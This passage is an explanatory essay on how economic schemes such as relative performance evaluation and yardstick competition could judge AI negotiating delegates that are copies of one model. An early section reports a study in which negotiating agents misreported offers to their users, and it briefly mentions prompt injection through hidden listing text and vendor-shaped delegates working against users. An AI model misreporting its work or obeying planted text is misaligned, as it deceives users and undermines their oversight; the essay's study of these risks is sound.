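# Judging an AI delegate by its copies: relative performance evaluation and yardstick competition among identical agents

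## The problem of judging a delegate by its results

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates, buys or sells for a user. Its vendor (the company that develops or operates it) can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each working for a different user. Comparing the copies' results seems useful, because if one user's delegate paid far more than the others, something may have gone wrong with it. Economists have two established schemes for judging an agent by the results of similar agents, relative performance evaluation and yardstick competition. They developed both for people and firms, which differ from one another in ways that copies of a model do not.

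Both schemes address the principal-agent problem. A principal is a person or firm on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the examples of a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient. The agent chooses how to act, and the principal cannot see the choice. The principal sees only a result, which in Holmström's simplest version is the agent's effort plus outside factors such as market conditions or measurement errors. Economists call this difficulty moral hazard. "Effort" here covers any hidden choice that matters to the principal. The outside factors cause the problem, because without them the principal could pay a fixed wage for any result that proper effort would produce and nothing for a worse one.

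Suppose ten thousand people each ask the same AI assistant to buy them a three-year-old car. Each user is a principal, and the assistant is the delegate. The user writes a few lines about the model, mileage and budget, and some days later receives only the final price, say $31,400. The user would like to have seen how many dealers the delegate wrote to, how low it opened, and whether it took the second offer when a better one was coming, but could not observe any of this.

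The company CarEdge offers a service much like this. *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (Smith, 2025) reports that CarEdge launched an AI negotiator in July 2025 and had over 2,000 paying customers by September. Its chief executive said the company creates "instances" of agents, each with its own email address and phone number, which haggle with dealers for a customer. Customers pay $40 for a month of access.

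A language model does not get tired or bored, but delegating to one could still create moral hazard. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that designers can give a system an imperfect objective, which it then pursues against the user's interests. Users also seldom build their own delegates, so a vendor or an advertiser may have shaped the delegate's behaviour to suit itself. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call such parties "shadow principals". The operator's costs could also create moral hazard. If it charges a flat fee, as CarEdge does, each further message to a dealer adds slightly to its computing bill and brings in nothing, except perhaps a better reputation. It therefore has the same incentive to do less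 work as a house painter on a fixed-price job, though nothing suggests that CarEdge cuts its haggling short for this reason.

The price may not reveal such conduct. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models over seven bargaining games, including the sale of a used car. In the runs that included a user, another language model played that role. Like the car buyer, the user could talk to its agent but could not read what the agent wrote to the other side. In about 13% of those runs, the agent misreported the negotiation to its user, for instance by overstating the other side's offer. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between misreporting and the agent's payout was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A user who cares only about the price may not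 mind the misreporting, but a user deciding whether to trust the delegate with the next purchase needs to know about it and cannot detect it from the payout.

People can also fail to notice that they got a worse price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel versions of the same market. In two of the versions, participants got either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 at random. Across all four, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the bundle that Haiku got them. They could compare all four sets of results when they ranked them, while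 the car buyer has only one result.

### What moves a single price

Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks partly by how easily someone can verify the outcome. A car purchase is hard to classify this way. Anyone can check the price, but it is harder to check whether a better negotiator would have paid less, because the price depends on much besides the delegate's skill.

The price a delegate pays for a used car depends partly on the market. The average three-year-old used car cost $32,039 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Edmunds' *Used-car shoppers can likely save more heading into 2027* (2026). US wholesale prices fell 1.1% between August and September, according to the index in Cox Automotive's *Manheim Used Vehicle Value Index Declines in September as Third-Quarter Depreciation Accelerates* (2026). If dealers passed on a fall of that size in full, the average three-year-old car would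 cost about $350 less, whoever bought it.

A delegate's results also depend on the counterparty. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI buyers and AI sellers haggled over real products, including cars. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyer models differed by only 2.6% of the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the price by up to 14.9%. On a $32,000 car, those figures would come to roughly $830 and $4,800. The models are old and the gap may have narrowed since, but in that experiment the price depended far more on the seller's model than on the buyer's.

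The user's instructions also matter, though it is less clear how much. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with a generous budget settled more readily, even when told to get the lowest price they could. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. All participants had the same goal and facts, but the results varied systematically with who had written the instructions. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

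The last factor is chance, some of which arises inside the machine. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then draws one. Answers can vary even when operators set the software to always take the most likely token. In the experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests on that setting for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because a server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Batch size depends on traffic, so a little of the luck in one user's car purchase may come from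 how many other people were using the service at that moment.

A small difference in wording can change the rest of an agent's run, because agents build on what they have already written. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs from identical set-ups often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions. One agent solved 52.9% of its tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Haggling is a different task from coding, but it also builds on earlier replies, and there is no obvious reason to expect its results to be more consistent.

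### What makes two delegates identical

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training fixes, but everything else about them may differ. One user's copy has a note in memory that its owner dislikes red cars, another has access to a paid price guide, and each is writing to its own dealers. The weights fix a policy, which is a rule that maps what a copy sees to the odds of each thing it might do. Identical delegates would have the same odds of each reply if they saw exactly the same text, but they can behave quite differently because they almost never see the same text.

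Agents that share a brand name are not necessarily copies of one delegate. In Project Deal, the same broken bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Both models are called Claude, but they have different weights and therefore different policies. Likewise, a vendor that quietly sends some of its users to a cheaper model is no longer serving them all with copies of one delegate. CarEdge builds on existing language models and adds its own pricing data and negotiation training. Such additions may lie outside the weights, but if every copy gets the same ones, they affect the comparison just as a feature of the weights would.

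### The result as a sum

Let y_i stand for the result of user i, measured in dollars saved against a reference price that someone fixes before the search begins. The reference only sets the zero of the scale. It should not come from the dealer. CarEdge cites a Toyota RAV4 that its agent brought down from a first quote of $37,356 to $35,600, but a dealer who expects haggling can simply quote more at the start, and the "saving" grows while the buyer pays the same. With that settled, the result is a sum of five terms:

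y_i = q + c + u_i + m_i + e_i

- q is the quality of the shared policy: what it saves a typical user in an ordinary market. It carries no subscript because every copy has the same policy.
- c is the common shock, an outside event such as a market-wide price rise that moves every user's result together.
- u_i covers the user's instructions and circumstances, such as the budget, the choice of car and the dealers within driving distance.
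- m_i is a fault or interference that affects this copy only. A price-lookup tool might return stale figures, or a dealer might hide text in a listing that turns the delegate against its user (a trick known as prompt injection). For most copies m_i is zero.
- e_i is individual noise: the random draws inside the model, and luck such as which salesperson happens to answer. Over many users it averages out to zero.

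The equation keeps the additive form of Holmström's "effort plus outside factors" but splits it into more terms to suit copies of one model. This split is a simplification. For example, Zhu and colleagues observed a readiness to settle early that is a trait of the policy but appears only when the user names a large budget, so it belongs partly to q and partly to u_i.

Even so, the sum makes the user's difficulty plain. Suppose the reference price is $32,000 and the delegate pays $31,400. The saving is $600, and any of these (invented) histories would produce it:

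| Term | Good policy, rising market | Poor policy, falling market | Good policy, faulty copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, shared policy | +$1,000 | +$200 | +$1,000 |
| c, common shock | −$350 | +$350 | $0 |
| u_i, instructions and circumstances | +$200 | −$100 | −$150 |
| m_i, fault in this copy | $0 | $0 | −$500 |
| e_i, individual noise | −$250 | +$150 | +$250 |
| Saving | $600 | $600 | $600 |

All three users have received the same message about the same price, but the first has a good delegate and should keep it, the second should look for another model, and the third should report a fault.

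If the ten thousand users had hired human negotiators, the first term would be q_i instead of q, because negotiators differ in skill and care. Once a principal had allowed for the market and the other factors, a difference in results would be evidence of who was better. Copies all have the same q, so comparing their results subtracts q along with c and cannot reveal a flaw in their shared policy. If q is $200 where a sound policy would have made it $1,000, each user still loses $800, and the ten thousand together lose $8 million.

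Relative performance evaluation means judging or paying an agent by the gap between its own result and the peer average, which is the mean result of the other agents in its comparison group. Holmström argued for it on the grounds that the other agents' results carry information about the outside factors the agent faced. In yardstick competition, which the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985 for regulated monopolies, a regulator bases a firm's payment on the costs of similar firms rather than its own, so a firm that cuts its costs keeps the savings.

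## How comparison removes shared luck

Relative performance evaluation grew out of a more general result about which facts a contract should depend on. Suppose a leasing company employs human buyers to haggle for used cars. It sees how much each buyer saves but not how hard the buyer tried. A flat salary gives the buyers no financial reason to push for a lower price. A share of the savings does, but then a market-wide price rise will cut their pay through no fault of their own. Most people dislike this risk, so the company must offer higher average pay to keep them. It would therefore gain from any information that let it reward effort while exposing the buyers to less luck.

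Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gave the exact condition under which a further signal helps. Economists now call it the informativeness principle: a signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result already shows. Write y for the result, s for the signal and a for the hidden action. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of y and s splits like this:

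p(y, s | a) = p(y | a) × p(s | y)

The action a does not appear in the last factor, so once the company knows the result, each possible signal has the same probability whether the buyer worked or idled. Basing pay on the signal would therefore only add randomness to the buyer's wage.

Holmström illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take. A break-in is then some evidence of carelessness, and the insurer should charge a deductible. The size of the loss adds no evidence, so the insurer should cover everything above the deductible.

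Some signals are direct evidence of effort. In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine can also stop because of a component he doesn't control. The best contract pays him more for the same running time if that component failed. The better he does his work, the less likely the parts he maintains are to fail first, so a failure elsewhere is evidence that he worked hard. A signal can also help indirectly, by revealing the agent's luck. A market-wide price rise is not evidence of how hard the leasing company's buyers tried, but it makes a small saving weaker evidence of idleness.

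Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. Noise makes a cautious employee's pay more erratic, but the principal can limit this by giving the signal a small weight. The improvement in incentives grows in proportion to the weight and the added risk grows with its square, so a small enough weight always does more good than harm. The theorem does not give the size of the benefit, which may be negligible.

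The argument assumes that the agent dislikes risk. An agent who did not mind risk could pay the company a fixed fee for the job and keep every dollar saved, which would give it a full incentive without any further signals. Few employees would accept these terms, but it is less clear that copies of an AI model need insurance against luck.

### What the peers' results reveal

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström applied the principle to groups of agents. One buyer's savings are evidence about the market that another buyer also faced, though not direct evidence of how hard that other buyer worked. A buyer who saves $300 in a month when colleagues average $700 can't easily blame the market, but the same $300 looks like good work if colleagues average $100.

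The buyer's result depends on a market that the buyer cannot control, and comparing it with colleagues' results removes some of that dependence. Holmström makes this point in reply to an objection based on the controllability principle, the accounting rule that people should answer only for what they can control. Relative performance evaluation seems to break that rule because nobody controls a colleague's results.

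Holmström showed that, under certain assumptions, the company needs only the average of the colleagues' results and can ignore their spread, best and worst, because the average contains all the information those results give about the common shock. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, report that his result covers both shocks that add to output and shocks that multiply it. Magill and Quinzii (2006), in *Common shocks and relative compensation*, note that it also relies on the shocks following a normal distribution, or bell curve.

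The reason is easiest to see in the additive case. Leave out instructions and faults, so that a buyer's result is y_i = q_i + c + e_i: the buyer's own effort and skill, the common shock and individual noise. Suppose there are n buyers, so that each has n − 1 peers, and that the peers all put in the same normal effort q. With normal noise of equal variance, the probability of the peers' results, given c, depends on the sum of their squared deviations from q + c. That sum splits into two parts, where ȳ is the peer average:

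Σ(y_j − q − c)² = Σ(y_j − ȳ)² + (n − 1)(ȳ − q − c)²

Only the last part contains c, and it depends on the data only through ȳ. Two groups of the same size with the same average therefore give the same evidence about the market, however widely their results vary.

With other kinds of noise, a small group's average may lose some information, but this matters less as the group grows. *Prizes and incentives* (Nalebuff and Stiglitz, 1983) gives the example of a school test of unknown difficulty, where the average mark in a large class shows how hard the test was.

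Holmström concluded that "competition per se is worthless." Comparing agents helps only by providing information, and it provides none if they share no common shock.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove this last point by construction. Suppose two buyers work in unconnected markets and the company pays $1,000 to whichever saves more. A buyer who has saved $600 might have an even chance of winning, depending only on the other buyer's luck. The company could replace this gamble with a sure payment that the buyer values equally. For anyone who dislikes risk, that payment is below $500. If the company does this for every level of savings, each level is worth as much to the buyer as before, so the incentive to save is unchanged but the company pays less.

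The proof assumes that people care only about their pay and effort. Some also care about beating others. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), lists a taste for status among the reasons to use relative pay.

### How much weight the average deserves

Subtracting the peer average removes the market's luck but adds the peers' individual luck. The company therefore has to choose how much of the average to subtract. A short derivation from the additive model gives the best weight.

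Let C be the variance of the common shock and E the variance of each agent's individual noise, and let all these sources of luck be independent. The company bases pay on y_i − kȳ, where k is the weight on the peer average. A buyer's effort changes y_i but not ȳ, so an extra dollar saved raises the buyer's pay by the same amount whatever k is. The weight affects only the risk, and the best weight is the one that leaves the least variance:

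Variance = (1 − k)²C + E + k²E/(n − 1)

The first term is the market luck that remains, the second is the buyer's own luck, and the third is luck imported from the peers. Raising k shrinks the first term and enlarges the third. The total is smallest when (1 − k)C = kE/(n − 1), which gives

k = (n − 1)C / ((n − 1)C + E)

Putting this weight back into the variance leaves

E + CE / ((n − 1)C + E)

Suppose the market moves savings with a standard deviation of $100, and individual luck moves them with a standard deviation of $50. Then C is 10,000, E is 2,500, and the variance of a single raw result is 12,500.

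| Number of peers | Best weight k | Remaining variance | Standard deviation | Variance if the company subtracts the whole average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 12,500 | $112 | not applicable |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4,500 | $67 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3,088 | $56 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 2,744 | $52 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 2,525 | $50 | 2,525 |

Comparison with one peer removes almost two-thirds of the variance, and adding 99 more peers removes much less. The variance can't fall below 2,500 however many peers are added, because the buyer's individual luck doesn't affect anyone else's result. If the company pays ten cents for each dollar saved, comparison with a hundred peers cuts the standard deviation of a buyer's pay from about $11 to $5, while the reward for saving another dollar stays at ten cents.

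The last column shows the results when the company uses the plain gap, which means setting k to 1. This works almost as well as the best weight when there are many peers, but it can do harm with few peers and a calm market. If we swap the two standard deviations, so that the market contributes $50 and individual luck $100, subtracting one peer's whole result raises the variance from 12,500 to 20,000. The best weight is then only 0.2, and it lowers the variance to 12,000, a small gain from a noisy signal that is consistent with the 1979 theorem.

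The calculation assumes that the peers' effort is fixed, but a scheme that cuts one person's pay when colleagues do well may change how they all behave. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude. If all the buyers agreed to work less, their average would fall and none of them would look bad by comparison.

### Paying by rank

A rank-order tournament is a coarser kind of relative performance evaluation. The principal uses only the agents' ranking and ignores by how much one agent outperformed another. Examples include a promotion for the best of several candidates and a prize for salesperson of the year.

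Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that if workers are indifferent to risk, pay by rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay by output. Some workers who dislike risk prefer pay by rank. According to Green and Stokey, which scheme is better for such workers depends on how large the shock common to all workers is relative to the other randomness in output.

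Suppose the company offers a bonus to any car buyer who saves more than the usual amount. A diligent buyer wins it half the time. Slacking reduces average savings by $50 and, with the original standard deviations and normally distributed luck, lowers the chance of a bonus to about 33%. If the bonus goes instead to the better of two buyers, and the other one is diligent, slacking lowers the chance to about 24%. Slacking hurts a buyer's chances more in this tournament because the market affects both buyers equally and cannot change who wins. Without the market shock, a slacker's chance of beating the fixed standard would fall to 16%, while the chance of winning the tournament would stay at 24% because the rival's luck still affects the comparison.

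Green and Stokey proved a general version of this by comparing the best tournament with the best set of individual contracts. The individual contracts do better when there is no common shock, but the tournament does better when the shock varies widely enough. In a large enough group, the tournament does about as well as the contracts a principal could write if they saw the shock directly, because an agent's rank then reveals almost exactly what it produced net of the shock.

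The company also needs to know less to run a tournament. The best weight k depends on C and E, so to set it the company must know how volatile the market is. In Green and Stokey's model, the best set of prizes does not depend on the distribution of the common shock. Ranking can also work despite some kinds of mismeasurement. Fleckinger and colleagues consider an evaluator who sometimes records two bad results as two good ones. Individual bonuses then reward failure, and if the mistake is common enough, a tournament is cheaper.

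Nalebuff and Stiglitz studied a shock that multiplies the return to effort. Their tournaments adapt to it well: when effort becomes more productive, everyone works harder for the same prizes, and the principal does not have to rewrite the contract. They also found several ways for a tournament to fail:

- With one prize and many contestants, each has so little chance of winning that doing nothing becomes attractive. A penalty for the worst performer works better.
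- If individual luck plays almost no part, a slight extra effort guarantees victory, and the contestants have no stable level of effort to settle on.
- If one contestant is sure to lose, nobody has much reason to try. When the principal knows who is stronger, a handicap like those in golf can restore the incentive.

### When pay should rise with the peers' results

In all these schemes, an agent receives less when its peers do better. Magill and Quinzii showed that it should sometimes receive more. The right direction depends on whether a favourable shock makes a given result weaker or stronger evidence of effort. If the shock simply adds to output, then under standard assumptions it weakens the evidence, and pay should fall as the peers' results improve. If the shock changes how much effort achieves, it can strengthen the evidence, in which case pay should rise.

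In a hypothetical market, dealers barely negotiate during a shortage, so a diligent buyer gets a good price on 22% of purchases and an idle one on 20%. In a glut, they get good prices on 80% and 40%. A good price is therefore 1.1 times as likely from the diligent buyer as from the idle one in the shortage, but twice as likely in the glut. A bad price is almost uninformative about effort in the shortage, but three times as likely from the idle buyer in the glut. When the peers do well, the company can infer a glut, and should then pay more for a good price and less for a bad one than if the peers had done badly. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of an example by Magill and Quinzii, who also describe the opposite case, in which effort matters most in bad times and success deserves the largest reward when others are failing.

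Magill and Quinzii apply this to the pay of chief executives. They cite a survey in which only 20% of large US companies explicitly used relative performance, while most gave stock options whose value rose with the whole market. Many finance scholars regard such options as paying for luck, but Magill and Quinzii answer that they may make sense if executives achieve most when the economy is expanding. Holmström also cautions that removing the oil price entirely from an oil company executive's pay would distort investment, because the executive ought to respond to that price.

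An agent's pay can also rise with its peers' output, rather than fall, when agents care about one another's pay. DeMarzo and Kaniel (2021), in *Contracting in Peer Networks*, found this in a model where agents judge their wages against those of their peers, even when they all face a common shock.

A more radical objection is to Holmström's assumption that the principal, who cannot see what the agent does, knows everything the agent could do. In Kambhampati's *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent Agents*, the principal knows some of the available actions, suspects that there are others, and wants the contract that does best in the worst case. The agents share no common shock and cannot affect one another's output, so under the informativeness principle each agent's pay should depend only on its own result. Kambhampati proved that joint performance evaluation, in which an agent's pay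 rises with the other agents' results, gives the principal a better guarantee than any contract that bases each agent's pay on its own result alone.

In one of his examples, scaled up into dollars, two agents each have a task worth $100 if it succeeds. The method the principal knows about always works and costs the agent $25 in effort. The principal pays $50 for a success, so an agent who uses this method comes out $25 ahead. Now suppose there is also a shortcut that takes no effort and works slightly more than half the time. An agent who takes it expects slightly more than $25 and so prefers it. The principal then collects about $50 per agent on average, pays out $25 and keeps $25.

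Suppose instead that the principal pays an agent $50 only if both agents succeed. As long as the other agent uses the reliable method, the shortcut is as tempting as before. If both take the shortcut, however, both succeed only about a quarter of the time, so the principal pays each agent about $12.50 on average and keeps the other $37.50. Joint pay therefore reduces what the principal pays when both agents take the shortcut, without making the shortcut less attractive to them.

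Relative pay has the opposite effect, because it is highest when one agent succeeds and the other fails, and this is more likely when both take shortcuts. Kambhampati showed that for two agents with the same known actions, the same contract and two possible results, relative pay cannot beat the best separate contracts, and every optimal contract is joint. This part of the proof assumes the outcome most favourable to the principal when the agents' incentives allow several. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) reached the same conclusion for agents who are identical as well as independent.

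These proofs assume that there is no shared luck, so they do not refute the case for removing it. A volatile market gives a principal a reason to compare the agents, and unknown shortcuts give a reason to reward them together. When a principal faces both, neither result shows which reason should take priority.

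## How yardstick competition sets pay from the results of others

The leasing company compared its buyers to take luck out of their pay, but a regulator can also compare firms to learn how cheaply a well-run firm could operate. Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) applied this idea to franchised monopolies, such as water companies that each serve one town. Customers cannot switch to another supplier, so a regulator sets the price. The regulator can see from a company's accounts what a unit of water costs to supply, but it does not know how far that cost would fall if the managers replaced leaking pipes or reorganised the repair crews.

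The simplest rule sets the price equal to the company's own unit cost and refunds whatever it spends on improvements. *技術選択とヤードスティック競争* ("technology choice and yardstick competition"), a Japanese university note on Shleifer's model, shows that the company's profit is then zero whatever unit cost it chooses. The company therefore has no financial reason to cut its costs, and its managers probably won't if doing so is any trouble to them.

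A fixed price would give the company a full incentive to cut costs, because it would keep every dollar it saved. But the regulator would have to guess the right price. If the guess is too high, customers overpay, and if it is too low, even an efficient company may be unable to cover its costs.

Shleifer's scheme avoids the guess by setting each company's price from the costs of identical companies elsewhere, so a company can't raise its price by letting its own costs rise.

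### The rule and the cost it leads to

Suppose several identical companies each serve their own town. At a price p, each sells q(p) units. Company i has a unit cost of c_i and has spent R(c_i) to bring it down to that level, with each further reduction costing more than the last. The regulator sees these two figures in the accounts, but it does not know the function R, so it can't work out which cost would be best. It sets two payments:

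- The price company i may charge is c̄, the average unit cost of the other companies.
- The transfer it receives from the government is R̄, the other companies' average spending on cost reduction.

The company's profit is therefore

profit_i = (c̄ − c_i) × q(c̄) − R(c_i) + R̄

The company controls only c_i. If it lowers c_i slightly, it saves that amount on each of the q(c̄) units and keeps the whole saving, because its price stays the same. It should go on cutting until the next reduction would cost as much as it saves:

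−R′(c_i) = q(c̄)

Here −R′ is the extra spending needed for each further dollar off the unit cost. Identical companies facing the same problem end up at the same cost c, so c̄ equals c and the condition becomes −R′(c) = q(c). This is also the condition for the efficient cost, at which the last dollar spent on cost reduction saves one dollar. Customers pay the unit cost, and the transfer covers each company's spending, so every company breaks even. Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) note in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* that this is the only equilibrium if the companies act independently.

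Suppose each town buys 100 units whatever the price. A company's unit cost is $10 if it spends nothing to reduce it, and lowering it to c dollars takes 25(10 − c)² dollars of spending. Going from $10 to $9 costs $25, from $9 to $8 another $75, and from $8 to $7 another $125. Each step saves $100, so only the first two are worth taking. The formula gives the same answer because −R′(c) = 50(10 − c), which equals 100 when c is 8.

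If all the other companies are at $8, the company receives $800 from its customers and a $100 transfer. If they have all stayed at $10, it receives $1,000 from its customers and no transfer.

| Company's unit cost | Cost of supply | Spending on cost reduction | Total cost | Profit if the others are at $8 | Profit if the others are at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | −$100 | $0 |
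| $9 | $900 | $25 | $925 | −$25 | $75 |
| $8 | $800 | $100 | $900 | $0 | $100 |
| $7 | $700 | $225 | $925 | −$25 | $75 |

A company that keeps its cost at $10 while the others are at $8 loses $100. One that cuts its cost to $7 loses $25, because it spends $125 to save $100. With demand fixed, $8 is the best choice whatever the others do, because their costs affect how much the company is paid but not which cost earns it the most. The regulator therefore gets every company to the efficient cost without knowing the formula for R.

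Like the peer average, the yardstick adjusts for common shocks. If electricity becomes more expensive for every company, the price each may charge rises too.

Regulators that cannot pay transfers can instead set a price at which a company with the others' costs would just break even. In the example that price is $9, with $8 to cover supply and $1 to recover the $100 of spending. The Japanese note shows that companies then choose the best cost possible without transfers. But if customers buy less at the higher price, each cut in unit cost applies to fewer units, so the companies will probably spend less on cutting costs.

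### Letting a high-cost firm fail

The scheme works only if a company that stays at $10 loses its $100. If it loses that much every year, it will eventually run out of money, but the town will still need water. The regulator will be tempted to raise the company's price enough to cover its costs, which would restore the old rule that profit is zero whatever the costs are. Managers who expect such a rescue have no reason to cut costs. The regulator therefore has to be willing to let a company go bankrupt, and presumably to find someone else to run the waterworks, and the companies have to believe that it is willing.

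How much this matters may depend on the length of the contract. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* considers a regulator that cannot promise never to renegotiate and can make a firm pay only up to some limit. With long-term contracts, the regulator does as well as if it could make that promise, but it does worse with a series of short-term contracts.

### Firms that are not identical

Some cost differences between real companies are outside their managers' control. Suppose one town lies 200 metres above the others, and pumping water uphill adds $1 to the unit cost for each 100 metres. The company there starts with a unit cost of $12, and its efficient cost is $10. If the regulator pays it the others' $8 per unit, it loses $200 a year even when its managers do everything right.

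Shleifer extended the scheme to companies whose differences the regulator can observe. The regulator uses a regression to estimate how unit cost varies with traits such as height above sea level, then pays each company the cost predicted for its traits. The hilltop company gets $10, which exactly covers its costs if it is efficient. It still can't increase its payment by wasting money, as long as its own costs have little or no effect on the estimate.

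The regression should include only traits that a company can't change. If the regulator made an allowance for old pipes, for example, a company could get a higher price by not replacing them. The regulator also has to know which traits matter. If it leaves one out, some companies will lose money through bad luck and others will make profits they did nothing to earn.

British regulators met these difficulties after the utilities were privatised. Oxera's *Has yardstick competition had its day?* (2005) reports that costs still varied considerably among electricity distributors after two decades of regulation. The remaining gaps might have come from inefficiency, data errors or different operating conditions. These causes become harder to tell apart as companies close the larger gaps. The risk of mistaking ordinary variation for waste, and so setting prices too low, is greatest when the regulator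 compares every company with the cheapest one.

The regulators also had few companies to compare, and mergers in the water industry left them with fewer. The water regulator, Ofwat, responded partly by comparing parts of companies, such as individual sewage works. The electricity regulator, Ofgem, found in 2004 that companies had followed its accounting guidelines inconsistently, and it had to adjust the figures. The telephone company BT had no obvious British counterpart, so the regulator, Ofcom, compared it with local telephone companies in the United States, after removing items that would have distorted the comparison, such as emergency calls.

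### Medicare's fixed payments to hospitals

Regulators have used yardstick competition for Dutch and Spanish energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) describes the results as mixed. The best-known case is Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Shleifer described its payment system as very similar to his scheme.

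Until 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for the treatment they had provided, so a longer stay generally brought in more money. The government then switched to a flat payment for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating patients in the same diagnosis-related group, such as hip fractures or strokes. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) explains that a hospital that treats a patient for less than the payment keeps the difference. As hospitals economise, the national average falls and the payments fall with it, which passes the savings on to taxpayers. Medicare also adjusts the payments for local wages and for whether the hospital is urban or rural, much as Shleifer's regression would.

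Hospitals soon began sending patients home earlier. Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, compared 14,012 Medicare patients treated for one of five diseases in 1981–82 or 1985–86. The average stay fell by 24% between the two periods.

Part of that fall may have come from moving patients elsewhere. Newhouse and Byrne (1988) pointed out that the usual figures covered only short-stay, acute-care hospitals. When they counted all Medicare patients, the average stay rose between 1981 and 1984, although by 1985 it was below the 1981 level. It rose because a markedly larger share of patients stayed more than 60 days. This fits a shift of long-stay patients into hospitals and units exempt from the new payments, which would mean that some of the apparent saving was a cost moved outside the comparison.

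The more serious worry was about quality. A fixed payment rewards a hospital for treating a patient efficiently, but it rewards the hospital just as much for leaving out care the patient needed. Tangerås notes that the hospital also has a reason to provide better care if that attracts more patients, because it is paid for each admission. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether quality will rise or fall.

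Kahn and colleagues found no general harm. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, though shorter stays would lower this figure by moving some deaths outside the hospital. The share who died within 180 days of admission is a better measure. Adjusted for how sick the patients were, it hardly changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%.

*Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises results for 16,758 patients at 300 hospitals in five states. One clear sign of trouble was that the proportion discharged in an unstable condition rose by three percentage points, an increase of 22%. Of the patients discharged in an unstable condition, 16% died within 90 days of leaving hospital, compared with 10% of those discharged in a stable condition. Deaths still fell overall, which Draper and colleagues attribute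 to other improvements in care. But care had already been improving before 1983, and the researchers had no control group because the whole country changed systems at once. Without the new payments, death rates might have fallen further or less far.

Tangerås proposes regulating cost and quality together, using an imperfect indicator of quality such as patient surveys or outside reviews of doctors. In his model, hospitals know more than the regulator about their own productivity, so the regulator must leave them some profit. Comparing hospitals reduces that profit, which lets the regulator demand both lower costs and better care.

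### Why firms might agree to stay costly

Shleifer warned that firms could defeat the scheme by colluding. In the water example, though, collusion earns the companies no money. If they all stay at $10, each receives $1,000 and spends $1,000, so its profit is zero, the same as if they were all at $8. Collusion helps only if someone in the companies prefers high costs for another reason, such as managers who want to avoid the effort of a reorganisation.

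Suppose two companies must each choose between costs of $8 and $10, and avoiding the reorganisation is worth $30 to each company's managers. If both stay at $10, both sets of managers are $30 better off than if both had cut to $8. But if only one stays at $10, it loses $100, which outweighs the $30. If the other company stays at $10, cutting to $8 earns a $100 profit, which also outweighs the $30. Each company therefore does best by cutting its costs whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the regulator benefits from it. But companies that face each other year after year may learn to cooperate by staying at $10.

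Potters and colleagues tested this in a laboratory at Tilburg University. They paired students at random, and each pair played 50 rounds as the managers of two local monopolies. In every round, each student chose a unit cost between 0 and 25, learned the maximum price and then set a price. Students earned their firm's profit plus a "benefit of slack", which was greatest at a unit cost of 20. The rounds had no step for making agreements, so students could signal to each other only through their choices.

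Sixteen pairs played under Shleifer's rule, which set each firm's maximum price at the other firm's cost. Thirteen played under a uniform rule, which set both firms' maximum price at the average of their costs. The uniform rule gives a weaker incentive because a firm that cuts its cost by a dollar also lowers its own maximum price by 50 cents.

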